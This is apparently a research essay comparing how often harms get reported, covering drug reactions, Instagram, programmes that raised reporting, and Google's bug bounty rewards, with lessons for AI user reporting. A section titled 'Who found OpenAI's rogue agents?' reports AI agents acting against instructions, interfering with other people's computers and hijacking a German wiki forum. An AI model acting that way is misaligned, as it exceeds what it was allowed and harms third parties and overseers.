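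At the other extreme, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) covers a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears, both sold in Latin America by the researchers' employer. Staff phoned 246 Peruvian glaucoma patients up to three times over 60 days and recorded 94 adverse reactions, or about 64 for every 10,000 daily doses. The company had sold 195 million daily doses of the glaucoma medicine in more than a dozen countries and received 75 spontaneous reports, or about 0.004 per 10,000 doses. By this measure, about one reaction in 16,600 was reported, a rate of 0.006%. The rate for the artificial tears was 0.004%.

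These numbers are less alarming than they look, because all the reactions found by phone were mild, and most were stinging or irritated eyes, which the product information already mentions. The calculation also assumes that patients used every dose sold and that reactions continue at the rate of the first month or two. But the comparison shows that people are more likely to report reactions that are more severe or not already listed. Of the 75 spontaneous reports about the glaucoma medicine, 18 described moderate or severe reactions and 19 described effects missing from the product information. Of the 94 reactions found by phone, none was worse than mild and only three were missing from the product information.

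Vaccine reporting shows the same pattern, with rates that vary widely. In *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (1995), Rosenthal and Chen found that the US system had received reports of around 70% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 2020, Miller and colleagues found that even for two serious conditions, the reporting rate varied greatly by vaccine, from 13% to 76% for anaphylaxis and from 12% to 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

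Hospitals' internal incident systems also miss most harm, even though the staff who are supposed to report it work on site. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Inspector General of the US health department, compared these systems with a review of Medicare patients' records and found that they had captured about 14% of the harmful events the reviewers identified. According to hospital administrators, most of the missed events went unreported because staff didn't see them as something to report.

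Reported cases differ from unreported ones in more than severity. A 2025 German study, *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, compared a year of spontaneous reports with cases that researchers had recorded systematically in emergency departments. The patients in the spontaneous reports were a median of 12 years younger and were taking a median of two drugs, compared with seven in the emergency departments. The reports often concerned new drugs or drugs in the news. Older patients taking many familiar drugs, whose reactions are hard to trace to any one drug, were much less likely to appear in the reports.

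### Bad experiences on Instagram

The nearest available comparison for AI users comes from Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and later spent two years as a consultant to Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, he stated that 51% of Instagram users surveyed had had a negative experience in the past week, that only 1% of those users reported the content, and that only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. At those rates, about 51 of every 10,000 users would report a bad experience in a given week, and about one would get the content taken down.

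Bejar is a critic of Meta, Instagram's owner, but these numbers predate the hearing. He sent them to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, in an email headed *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*.

The 51% seems to come from a survey that Instagram (2024) ran in the summer of 2021 and that later became public in a court case. It asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of problem, ranging from unwanted sexual advances and threats of self-harm to too many advertisements, app crashes, and a feeling that too few people saw one's posts. Someone annoyed by advertisements has no offending post to report, so the 1% probably understates how often people report the problems that reporting is meant for. But the 1% could also overstate reporting, for two reasons. Each person answered questions about only five of the 22 problems, so more than 51% had probably experienced at least one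 of them. Many people also had several bad experiences in a week, so the share of experiences that led to a report may have been below 1%.

Instagram users had remedies other than reporting, just as chatbot users can ask again. The most common response to a problem was to block or mute the account, and the second most common was to close the app. Both take seconds and work immediately, whereas a report had a 2% chance of getting the content removed. According to Bejar, well over 90% of the problems people reported at Facebook before 2015 broke no company rule, so the company often had no grounds for removing anything.

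Whether users finish a report can depend on the product's design. Bejar recalls that when his team at Facebook began to redesign the reporting questions for teenagers, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started them reached the end. After the redesign, 82% did.

### Who found OpenAI's rogue agents?

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running code, had acted against their instructions or interfered with other people's computers. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the September batch, the first under a new disclosure policy. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. If users had revealed most of them, that would be a striking success for user reporting.

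There is little sign that users were the first to notice these incidents, but in most cases it remains unclear who or what was. How the incidents became public is better documented. For instance, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) recounts how Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company had kept the hijacking to itself for weeks, so it already knew when the Reuters story came out.

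Other evidence suggests that OpenAI has more often told affected people about problems than heard about them from those people. By 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of those organisations may have complained first. But an organisation whose website behaves strangely often can't tell that an AI agent is responsible, let alone whose agent it is, and the person who gave the agent its task may never see what it did along the way.

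The company's own monitoring was not quick either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the incidents published in October "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The 19 published cases include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and OpenAI chose to publish, so they can't serve as the independent count needed to calculate a reporting rate.

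### No known rate for AI

Nobody appears to have published a reporting rate for AI safety problems. Mengesha and colleagues came closest by comparing harmful chatbot conversations with entries in the AI Incident Database, but their comparison does not show how many of the users involved pressed a report button or wrote to the developer.

Developers could measure the reporting rate themselves because, unlike a drug regulator, they often hold a record of what happened. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 100,000 conversations and find 50 with dangerous medical advice. If there were 10 million conversations that month, about 5,000 contained such advice. If users reported 40 of those, the reporting rate was 0.8%. The company would need people to confirm the cases, because an automated filter that wrongly flags even one conversation in 2,000 would add 50 false cases to the sample and halve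 the apparent rate. It would also need a survey to find out how many of the 5,000 users realised the advice was dangerous. The method works less well for agents, whose mistakes may show up only on somebody else's computer.

Until somebody does this, multiplying the number of AI reports by 17, based on the 94% underreporting rate in drug safety, would give an unreliable estimate, as the measured rates show.

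| Study | What the researchers counted | Where a report had to arrive | Share reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contreras-Salinas and colleagues | Mostly trivial reactions to two eye medicines | The manufacturer | 0.004% and 0.006% |
| Bejar | People with a bad experience on Instagram in the past week | Instagram | 1% |
| Buabeng and colleagues | Suspected reactions in local records in Ghana | The national centre | 3% |
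| Hazell and Shakir | Drug reactions of all kinds, median of 37 studies | Local, regional or national systems | 6% |
| Mittmann and colleagues | Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada | The national programme | 4% or 10% |
| *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* | Reactions to cancer drugs in China | The spontaneous reporting system | 31% (75% if severe) |
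| Graudins and colleagues | Severe skin reactions at one Australian hospital | Probably the hospital's own committee | 72% |

The 94% figure is a median of studies published by 2006, most of them about what doctors and hospitals reported to the authorities. Chatbot users have different duties and reporting channels, and are much less able to recognise a failure. Their reporting rate could well be lower than 6%, as the Instagram figure suggests. The share of users who complained hardly mattered for a failure as conspicuous as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because so many people encountered it.

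Even a correct average under-reporting rate would mislead anyone who applied it to each kind of failure separately. The Chinese hospital received 15 spontaneous reports of mild reactions and 15 of severe ones. If its staff had assumed that 94% of reactions went unreported, they would have estimated 250 of each. Active monitoring found 95 mild reactions and 20 severe ones.

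## What has raised the reporting of drug reactions?

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), by Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, describes one of the largest increases in reporting that a randomised trial has produced. In early 2004, doctors in northern Portugal were reporting about one drug reaction a year for every hundred doctors. That March, researchers began visiting some of them to explain why reporting matters and how to do it.

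The trial covered every doctor in the region's National Health System. The researchers divided them into 15 clusters and assigned four of these, with 1,388 doctors, to receive visits. The 5,063 doctors in the other 11 clusters were the comparison group. Assigning whole clusters keeps close colleagues in the same group, so visited doctors are less likely to pass the advice on to comparison doctors.

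Each visit lasted an hour. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the visitors presented figures on deaths, illness and costs from drug reactions, and addressed the attitudes that stop doctors from reporting. They also left a reminder card and a report form. Figueiras and colleagues estimate that the visits raised reporting about tenfold over the next 13 to 16 months. The effect was greatest in the first four months but remained statistically significant for a year.

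The tenfold rise started from a low base, as these 1,388 doctors together sent in only about 11 reports a year before the visits. The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors per year, so at least nine in ten doctors still reported nothing in a given year. If every doctor attended, the project took about 11 hours of doctors' time for each extra report in the first year.

The additional reports seem to have been about as sound as the earlier ones. Assessors had judged that the drug definitely or probably caused the reaction in about 71% of the reports these doctors sent before the trial, and the published rates imply 72% for the additional reports. Fewer of the additional reports described serious reactions (33%, down from 57%), but more described reactions missing from the product information (31%, up from 21%). The earlier percentages are based on very few reports, so only large differences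 are meaningful.

### How long teaching works

Later trials were less encouraging. In *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues (2015) held group sessions for doctors in Spain and measured how long the benefit lasted. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, reports rose 1.65-fold over eight months, but the improvement didn't last beyond the fourth month. Reports in which the drug was definitely or probably to blame rose only 1.13-fold, which is compatible with no rise. Much of the increase may therefore have come from reports in which the drug's role was doubtful.

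The Portuguese researchers also tried telephone calls, a cheaper method than visits. They split their four visited clusters again, holding workshops in two and telephoning people in the other two. *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal* covers the pharmacists. The researchers assigned 103 to workshops and 261 to telephone interviews, and used 1,103 others for comparison. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this trial along with 14 other studies and concluded that meeting people in person appeared to work better than a call of three to eight minutes. Workshops also reached a larger share of those invited, with 27% to 81% taking part, compared with 8% to 36% for the calls.

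Shalviri and colleagues estimate that reports of drug reactions tripled across five cluster-randomised trials of teaching sessions. Four of the trials used the same Portuguese clusters, so the five are closer to two independent tests. In almost all the studies, the effect lasted no more than six months, and the reviewers suggest that hospitals might have to repeat the sessions twice a year.

Reporting also rose and then fell in two hospital programmes outside the review. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (2020), researchers randomly chose one of three medical centres to receive posters, lectures, online teaching and reminders. The odds of reporting there reached 74 times those at the other two, then gradually declined. Because only one centre received the programme, part of the difference could be due to other features of that centre. In *The Role of an Interventional Program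 for Improving Pharmacovigilance*, reporting at a children's hospital rose sharply during a teaching programme but was back to its starting level after a year.

Staff can also learn about reporting drug reactions without reporting them much more often. After a Vietnamese hospital gave its staff guidelines, teaching and new online reporting tools, more than 90% of them could answer the researchers' questions correctly. Yet reports rose only from 93 in the three months before the programme to 122 in the three months after, according to *Impact of multifaceted interventions on the knowledge, attitude, and practice* (2024).

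### Putting the form within reach

Hospital doctors often said they didn't report drug reactions because of a shortage of report cards. McGettigan, Golden and colleagues therefore displayed cards prominently, put one in each patient's chart on admission, and regularly reminded doctors to report (*Reporting of Adverse Drug-Reactions by Hospital Doctors and the Response to Intervention*, 1997). Reports increased about fivefold over three months. When the researchers stopped the spoken reminders but left the cards in place, reporting fell rapidly.

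A lack of cards therefore can't have been the main obstacle to reporting. There was no comparison hospital, so some of the fall might be due to the novelty wearing off, but doctors with a card in every chart still needed somebody to bring the subject up.

In a French hospital study, researchers added questions about drug reactions to the standard form that doctors already had to complete when a patient went home. Shalviri and colleagues calculate that reports doubled in this randomised comparison. The form prompted doctors to consider drug reactions for every patient, whereas a card in a chart is useful only to a doctor who thinks of reporting.

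Reporting also roughly doubled after other changes to the process, and the gains seem to have lasted longer than those from teaching. In Catalonia, the regional drug-safety centre enclosed a report card with its bulletin, and for some years doctors' prescription pads also contained cards. Portuguese hospitals put a link to the reporting form in their electronic patient records. The combined estimate from the Catalan and Portuguese studies is 1.95 times as many reports after one year and 1.8 times as many after two. An American hospital redesigned its online form for medication errors, with drop-down menus and standard screens, and two years later the number of reports was 2.1 times what was expected. None of these three studies had a comparison group, so other changes in the same years might explain part of the gains.

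A lasting increase in reporting can eventually yield more reports than a larger temporary one. If teaching triples reports for 14 months and then has no further effect, it produces as many extra reports as the hospital would normally receive in 28 months. A link that keeps reports at 1.8 times their usual level produces that many extra reports in about three years, and continues to add more after that. The hospital also has to pay for every repeat of the teaching, while a link costs little to keep.

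None of the 15 studies that Shalviri and colleagues reviewed had a computer fill in the report from the patient's record. In *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (2020), Li, Zaidi and colleagues call for better studies of electronic tools. A cluster-randomised trial of a phone app called Med Safety was still under way in Uganda when Shalviri and colleagues published their review.

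### Fees, lottery tickets and targets

An Irish team published a trial of paying a fee for drug reaction reports in 1990. A later Swedish experiment suggests that even a small reward may increase reporting. Researchers sent doctors in two counties the same letter about reporting, except that in one county it also promised two lottery tickets for each report. Over six months, the number of reports from that county rose by 59% compared with the same months a year earlier, while the number from the other county didn't change.

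The number of reports rose from about 36 to 57. The researchers selected the two counties instead of drawing many at random, so local events could have caused some of the increase. There was no sign that the tickets attracted trivial reports, as assessors rated 40% of the suspected reactions in the ticket county as serious, against 32% in the other. Of the doctors who had been offered tickets and answered the researchers' questions, 80% didn't believe that a small bonus would be a useful way to increase reporting, though here too doctors' statements about money may be a poor guide to their behavior.

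Larger rewards were combined with other measures, so it is hard to tell what effect the money had. At a Spanish hospital, doctors could earn 1% of their salary for reporting, but they also received reminder cards, a list of important reactions and two teaching meetings a year. A Chinese hospital also offered 1% of salary, and fined doctors twice that amount for failing to report a reaction. In Riyadh, the pharmacist with the most reports could become employee of the month if they also did well in other parts of the job, such as research. The title brought a day's leave and a better chance of an annual award worth an extra month's salary.

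Reporting rose in all three hospitals. In Riyadh, monthly reports increased by about 41, and the two-year total of 967 implies a rise from roughly 20 a month to 60. Shalviri and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the rewards by extending each hospital's earlier trend and comparing it with the actual number of reports. For Spain and China together, they estimate 4.3 times as many reports after a year as there would have been without the rewards, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 57, which is compatible with either a large fall or an enormous increase. The interval is wide partly because the two hospitals' results differed greatly and because a small error in an earlier trend grows as the trend is extended.

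The Spanish scheme is one of the few with evidence on whether the extra reports revealed risks, which is the purpose of reporting. Most studies count only the reports. Before the scheme began, reports from the hospital had revealed no signals, which are early indications of a previously unknown drug risk. Afterwards they revealed two signals and one other safety concern. Three findings are too few to establish that the scheme caused them.

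Shalviri and colleagues also looked for evidence that rewards or fines led to false reports, but none of the 15 studies had counted them. The Chinese scheme gave doctors an especially strong reason to report doubtful cases, since the fine for missing a reaction was twice the reward for reporting one. It is also unclear from these studies what happens when payment stops, because the researchers measured reporting while the rewards were on offer.

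Wales obtained a lasting increase by measuring reporting. In April 2014 it introduced a National Reporting Indicator, which tracks how many reports general practitioners send to the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's national system for reporting drug reactions. General practitioners sent 271 reports in the year before the indicator, 665 in its first year and 870 in its second. Reports from general practitioners in England rose by 37% over the same two years. If Wales had followed that trend, its general practitioners would have sent about 371 reports in the second year, so the actual total was about 2.3 times as high.

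Reports from other groups in Wales fell from 906 to 795 and then rose to 947, which suggests that no national campaign or drug scare had made everyone report more. Reporting by Welsh general practitioners kept rising through 2018–19, while the indicator was still in place. Nobody randomised this policy, and the number of reports doesn't measure their quality, but few studies of reporting have a comparison this good or a follow-up this long.

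### More people to ask

A hospital can also get more reports by accepting them from more people. *Adverse drug reactions* (Winstanley et al., 1989) describes a scheme at the Royal Liverpool Hospital that let pharmacists and nurses, as well as doctors, start a report. The hospital produced 14 reports in 1984, then 76, 102 and 94 in the next three years. Under the scheme, a pharmacist and a clinical pharmacologist also looked through new reports every week, so the increase may not have come only from letting more people report.

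The Yellow Card scheme began accepting reports from pharmacists in 1999, nurses in 2000 and patients in January 2005. In a report covered by the BMJ, doctors were reminded that these reports were meant to supplement their own, not replace them. The reminder was reasonable, because a doctor who knows that a nurse can report has one more reason to leave it to the nurse.

In a Swiss hospital study, a clinical pharmacist looked for reactions and encouraged doctors and nurses to report them. Shalviri and colleagues calculate an elevenfold increase in the reporting rate, the largest effect in their review. They regard the evidence as very uncertain because the researchers didn't assign the periods at random and the same person ran the programme and collected the results. Much of the increase may also have come from the pharmacist's own searching, which is closer to active surveillance than to persuading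 people to report.

Costa and colleagues note that patients describe their symptoms more fully than health professionals do and explain how a reaction affects daily life, while health professionals supply more clinical information. Australia began accepting patients' reports in 1964, but the European Union did not allow them in all member states until 2012. In 2014 patients still supplied only 9% of reports.

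The best test of what untrained patients notice comes from Texas in the 1980s. For *Patient-Initiated Postmarketing Surveillance* (1987), Fisher, Bryant and colleagues attached a notice to the medicine bags of 2,705 randomly assigned outpatients, asking them to phone a free number if they had any "new or unusual symptoms" in the next two weeks. The researchers analysed reports from 162 patients, about 6%. *Postmarketing Surveillance Of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Fisher and Bryant, 1992) compared those reports with interviews of 1,109 similar patients whom staff had contacted. The common reactions to antibiotics and antidepressants were much the same in both groups.

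Nausea or vomiting affected 6.4% of patients on the antibiotic doxycycline, compared with 0.4% to 1.5% of those on three other antibiotics, a difference that nobody had previously reported. Calls from a sample of 78 patients revealed the same pattern that the researchers found by interviewing 457.

These patients didn't have to work out whether the drug was to blame. Callers on doxycycline often mentioned dizziness, for example, but callers on other antibiotics mentioned it just as often, so the researchers could conclude that doxycycline wasn't the particular cause. A first call took 16 to 19 minutes on average, and a computer chose each question based on the previous answer. But patients couldn't report changes that only a laboratory test would reveal, and they tended to leave out symptoms that seemed mild, such as bruising easily, even though some of these can signal serious harm.

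The same researchers also tested paying patients (Bryant, Fisher and colleagues, 1990, in *Postmarketing Surveillance*). They invited 2,955 people to join a monitoring study, offering no payment, 10 dollars or 25 dollars. Compared with no payment, 10 dollars raised acceptance by 34% and 25 dollars raised it by 59%, so most of the increase came from the first 10 dollars. Raising the payment from 10 to 25 dollars, a 150% increase, raised acceptance by only about 19%, an elasticity (the percentage change in response divided by the percentage change in reward) of about 0.12.

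The share of participants whom the researchers classed as invalid fell from 13.5% without payment to about 7% with it, so payment didn't attract careless participants. Staff also spent less time chasing questionnaires. Patients earned the money for taking part, whether or not they had a reaction, so they had no financial reason to invent one. In a later study that also offered a modest payment, about 35% of those invited joined, and about 15% of the valid participants reported at least one change in their health.

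### Which remedy has the best evidence?

The table compares the main remedies. Most of its estimates come from Shalviri and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for lottery tickets and Wales are simple changes over time.

| Remedy | Comparison | Number of reports | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching session with reminder card and form | Randomly assigned clusters without teaching | 3.0 times (1.5 to 5.9) | Usually six months or less |
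| Letters or emails to Swedish practices | Randomly assigned practices without them | 1.3 times (0.4 to 3.9) | Measured at one year |
| Extra questions on a French discharge form | Randomised crossover | 2.1 times (1.1 to 3.8) | Unknown |
| Cards in bulletins and pads, or a link in patient records | Earlier trend | 1.95 times (1.3 to 2.9) | 1.8 times after two years |
| Redesigned online form for medication errors | Earlier trend | 1.8 times (1.2 to 2.8) | 2.1 times after two years |
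| Two lottery tickets per report | Another county | Up 59%, against no change | Measured for six months |
| Bonus of 1% of salary, with teaching or fines | Earlier trend | 4.3 times (0.3 to 57) | Unknown once payment stops |
| Official indicator in Wales | England | Up 221%, against 37% | Still rising after five years |
| Pharmacist who looks for cases | Non-randomised crossover | 11 times (6 to 21) | Unknown |

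Teaching has the strongest evidence that it works at all, because several randomised trials support it. Shalviri and colleagues still rate that evidence as low in certainty, partly because the trials' results varied so much. They give the evidence for the French discharge form the same rating and put everything else they reviewed in the lowest category. Nobody has measured the effects of the remedies in that category well, so some may still be good.

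The evidence for combining several remedies is thin, though reviewers often recommend it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Li and colleagues estimated a ninefold increase in reporting for combinations and a sevenfold increase for single remedies. The intervals around both estimates are wide enough to include no increase, so the difference between the estimates is weak evidence that combinations work better.

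### What carries over to AI users

The Portuguese visits reached doctors for an hour at their weekly staff meetings, but a company can't meet several hundred million ChatGPT users this way. The nearest substitute is a message in the product or by email, which is more like the Swedish letters, and those may have had no effect. The visits could also appeal to doctors' professional duty. A chatbot company could instead appeal to users' wish to protect other people, which many patients share.

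A report button that is always on the screen is like the card in every patient's chart, which had little effect after the reminders stopped. A question at the right moment should work better, as it did on the French discharge form. But doctors discharge a limited number of patients, many of whom have had a drug reaction, whereas most conversations with a chatbot are harmless. If one conversation in 2,000 contained dangerous medical advice, asking after every conversation would bother users unnecessarily 1,999 times for each failure it might catch. A developer would do better to ask when there is already a sign of a problem, such as a bad rating from the user or a flag from an automated filter.

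Reporting can be made easier for AI products than for drugs. A doctor may have to collect the patient's history, the dose and the dates from several places, while the company that runs a chatbot normally has the conversation and knows which model produced it. With the user's permission, the product could attach both to the report, so the user would only have to explain what was wrong. The hospital studies suggest that easier access could roughly double reporting among people who already know the system. They don't show how much further a largely completed report would raise it, or whether it would help users who didn't realise that the answer was dangerous.

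The Texas patients are more like AI users than doctors are, since the patients had no duty to report and no training. They could still give useful reports because the notice asked a simple question and the researchers did the analysis. An AI company could ask users about anything strange or worrying and compare the answers across versions of a model, much as the researchers compared antibiotics. However, patients notice nausea, while users may not notice bad advice because it can look exactly like good advice. The method would therefore suit failures that users can see, such as flattery or insults, better than confident errors about medicine.

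Paying a group of users to watch for problems would avoid rewarding invented reports, and the company would know how many people were watching. This could be expensive when failures are rare. Fisher and Bryant put the cost of their system at less than 50 dollars per patient. At 50 dollars each, paying 10,000 chatbot users to monitor for a month would cost 500,000 dollars. If each user had 30 conversations and one conversation in 2,000 contained dangerous medical advice, the group would encounter 150 such answers. Even if they noticed and reported every one, the company would pay more than 3,300 dollars per report.

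## Do larger bug bounties bring more and better reports?

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty, which covers security flaws in its websites and applications, from 31,337 to 101,010 dollars. Rewards had barely changed since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used the increase to study the effect of higher rewards. They all held positions at Google, which gave them access to records that outsiders never see.

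They counted 957 bugs that 487 researchers outside Google reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The count excludes duplicates and anything Google's engineers didn't accept as a vulnerability, so it doesn't show how many worthless reports the engineers also had to read. The comparison group was two other Google bounties whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for ways of abusing Google's products and one for open-source software. Together they received reports of 367 bugs from 199 people. If reports had risen in all three programmes, something other than the reward would probably have been responsible.

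Google sorts its systems into tiers by how much damage a flaw in them could do. When it raised its rewards, the top reward roughly tripled for Tier 0, where a flaw could affect users worldwide, and stayed the same for Tier 3. The change therefore gave people a reason to focus on important bugs as well as to look for more bugs overall.

### What the extra money bought

Economists express this kind of response as an elasticity, like the 0.12 for patients offered money to join a monitoring study. A 10% higher reward brings 10% more reports if the elasticity is 1, but only 2% more if it is 0.2.

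Before the change, Google received an average of 9.88 bugs a month that its reviewers rated high or critical in severity. Afterwards it received 15.33, an increase of 55%. The average payment for one of these bugs rose 230%, from $2,292 to $7,558. Dividing 55 by 230 gives an elasticity of 0.24.

The response was much stronger for high-merit bugs, Google's term for those submitted in reports of exceptional quality. The number of these bugs rose by 211% while the average payment for them rose by 157%, so the elasticity was 1.34. The table gives all four main estimates. The monthly rates and the payment increase for Tier 0 are approximations calculated from other figures that Wang and colleagues published.

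| Type of bug | Bugs per month | Average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 (up 37%) | 1,507 to 4,175 dollars (up 177%) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 (up 55%) | 2,292 to 7,558 dollars (up 230%) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 (up 211%) | 5,064 to 13,017 dollars (up 157%) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
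| Tier 0 | About 0.3 to 3.3 (up about 900%) | Up about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The Tier 0 estimate is very large but very uncertain, because it comes from about six bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. If Google had received nine such bugs beforehand instead of six, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. Dividing one percentage change by another also exaggerates the response when the number of bugs per month rises tenfold. A calculation with logarithms, which economists often prefer for large changes, gives the same order with a smaller gap: about 2.9 for Tier 0, 1.2 for high merit and 0.37 for high severity.

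Another reason for caution is that Google reorganised its published reward table at the same time. The old table grouped applications by how sensitive they were, while the new one uses numbered tiers, so the comparison for Tier 0 depends on how accurately Google labelled the earlier bugs.

A low elasticity makes extra reports expensive, because the company also pays the higher reward for reports it would have received anyway. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a month and pays 1,000 dollars for each. If the elasticity is 0.2 and the company raises the reward by 10%, it will receive 102 reports at 1,100 dollars each. Its bill will rise by 12,200 dollars for two more reports, or 6,100 dollars each. With an elasticity of 1.34, each extra report would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

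Judging by its averages, Google's monthly payments rose from about 53,000 dollars to about 202,000. Even if the higher rewards brought in all 13 extra bugs a month, each one cost Google over 11,000 dollars. That may still be a good price, since the bugs were more valuable on average and one serious breach could cost far more.

### More bugs, or better ones?

It isn't clear that the higher rewards caused the 37% rise in all bugs. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, and the comparison programmes grew by only 11%, but reports may already have been rising before July 2024. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which meant fitting separate trend lines to the months before and after the change and checking for a sudden jump between them. They estimated a jump of about 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of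 28, so the data are compatible with no jump.

Google also opened a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the main programme's total. When Wang and colleagues left them out of both periods, the overall increase disappeared. The rewards may still have had an effect. In December, Google offered some of its best bug hunters a large grant that drew them away from their usual work in the main programme, which could have hidden a real increase.

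The evidence that reports improved is stronger. The number of high-merit and Tier 0 bugs rose even with Cloud products excluded, and there was no similar rise in the comparison programmes. The July jump in Tier 0 bugs, about 2.3 a month, was statistically significant. The share of bugs from Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary applications, fell from about 29% to 14%, apparently because some people had moved to more important targets. However, the share of low-severity bugs also rose, from about 2% to 5%.

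These results cover only six months, and a serious bug can take months to find, so Wang and colleagues also looked at the figures up to September 2025. The total kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones. By then other companies had raised their own rewards and AI tools for bug hunting had spread, so it is hard to say what the 2024 increase contributed. The main results are best read as evidence about people working largely without AI.

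Even without larger bounties, outsiders can be useful because they find different bugs from developers' own security teams. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, reports significant differences between the bugs these two groups find, but also between the bugs outsiders find and those attackers exploit. It recommends that bounties steer people towards the flaws that attackers are likely to use. Google's experience with Tier 0 suggests that a reward table can do this.

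### Who responded

Much of the increase in valuable bugs came from veterans, people who had already reported something to the programme. Their output of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs rose significantly. Presumably they could have found such bugs before but hadn't thought them worth the effort.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the increase, but a small group of them were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. The difference wasn't due to one exceptional person, and nobody in the group had moved over from Google's other programmes.

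Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the higher rewards had attracted more skilled people, made newcomers work harder or drawn experts away from other companies' bounties. The answer matters much more to everyone else than to Google, because an expert who switches from looking for flaws in another company's products to looking for them in Google's doesn't necessarily make the public safer. As far as the researchers know, no major rival raised its rewards during those months. If several companies had raised theirs together, each would probably have gained less.

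Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professionals from incidental researchers, a group in which they include hobbyists. A higher reward can change where professionals look and how long they spend, because bug hunting is an important source of income for them. Incidental researchers need enough money to make reproducing the bug and writing it up worthwhile, but raising the reward further has little or no effect on them because people can't choose to come across more bugs by chance.

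This is an interpretation of the data, because the researchers had no information about anyone's job, income or reasons for reporting. The steady number of newcomers fits their explanation, but it could also mean that casual users hadn't heard about the new rewards. The number did grow in 2025, which could be a delayed response to the rewards or a result of better AI tools.

Google's reward table offers some support for their view. The lowest posted reward for a lesser flaw in one of its ordinary applications rose from 500 to 1,337 dollars, so casual finders could earn more too, yet the number of newcomers did not rise in 2024. But 500 dollars may already have been more than enough for most casual finders, so the study can't show what would happen if a company that pays nothing began to pay 50 dollars.

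### Evidence from other bounties

Earlier research also found that larger bounties bring only slightly more reports. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied companies that run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with bug hunters. Ng worked at HackerOne. Their data cover more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its average bounty would be expected to add only about half a report a month. That is an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, close to Google's 0.21 for all bugs.

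Sridhar and Ng think the true figure is probably higher, because they couldn't account for the severity of bugs. Severe bugs earn more but are harder to find, so a programme can pay high average bounties and still receive few reports, which would make bounties look less effective than they are. Their model also leaves about 60% of the variation in reports unexplained. Staff at HackerOne told them that newcomers, who are eager for exposure, care least about price, while the best hunters have more choice and care more. This fits the pattern at Google.

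Comparing rewards and reports over time can also mislead, because companies often raise rewards in response to a fall in reports. In Chromium Blog's *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012), Google announced larger rewards for flaws in its browser after a "significant drop-off" in reports from outside, which it took as a sign that bugs were becoming harder to find. Someone who compared only the size of rewards and the number of reports might conclude that high rewards discourage reporting.

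How a company divides its bounty money may matter as much as the amount. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared the bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. Chrome's programme spent about 580,000 dollars on 501 bounties, and Firefox's about 570,000 dollars on 190. According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Firefox paid a flat 3,000 dollars for each confirmed vulnerability. Chrome usually paid 500 or 1,000 dollars but offered up to 10,000 for serious finds, and the prospect of a large prize attracted people.

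Chrome received 2.6 times as many reports for about the same money, at an average of under 1,200 dollars each. The difference can't be attributed to the payment schemes alone, because the browsers had different designs and probably different numbers of flaws to find. In both programmes, most of the people who earned a reward earned only one. Some probably found a flaw while doing something else, while others may have tried bug hunting and given up.

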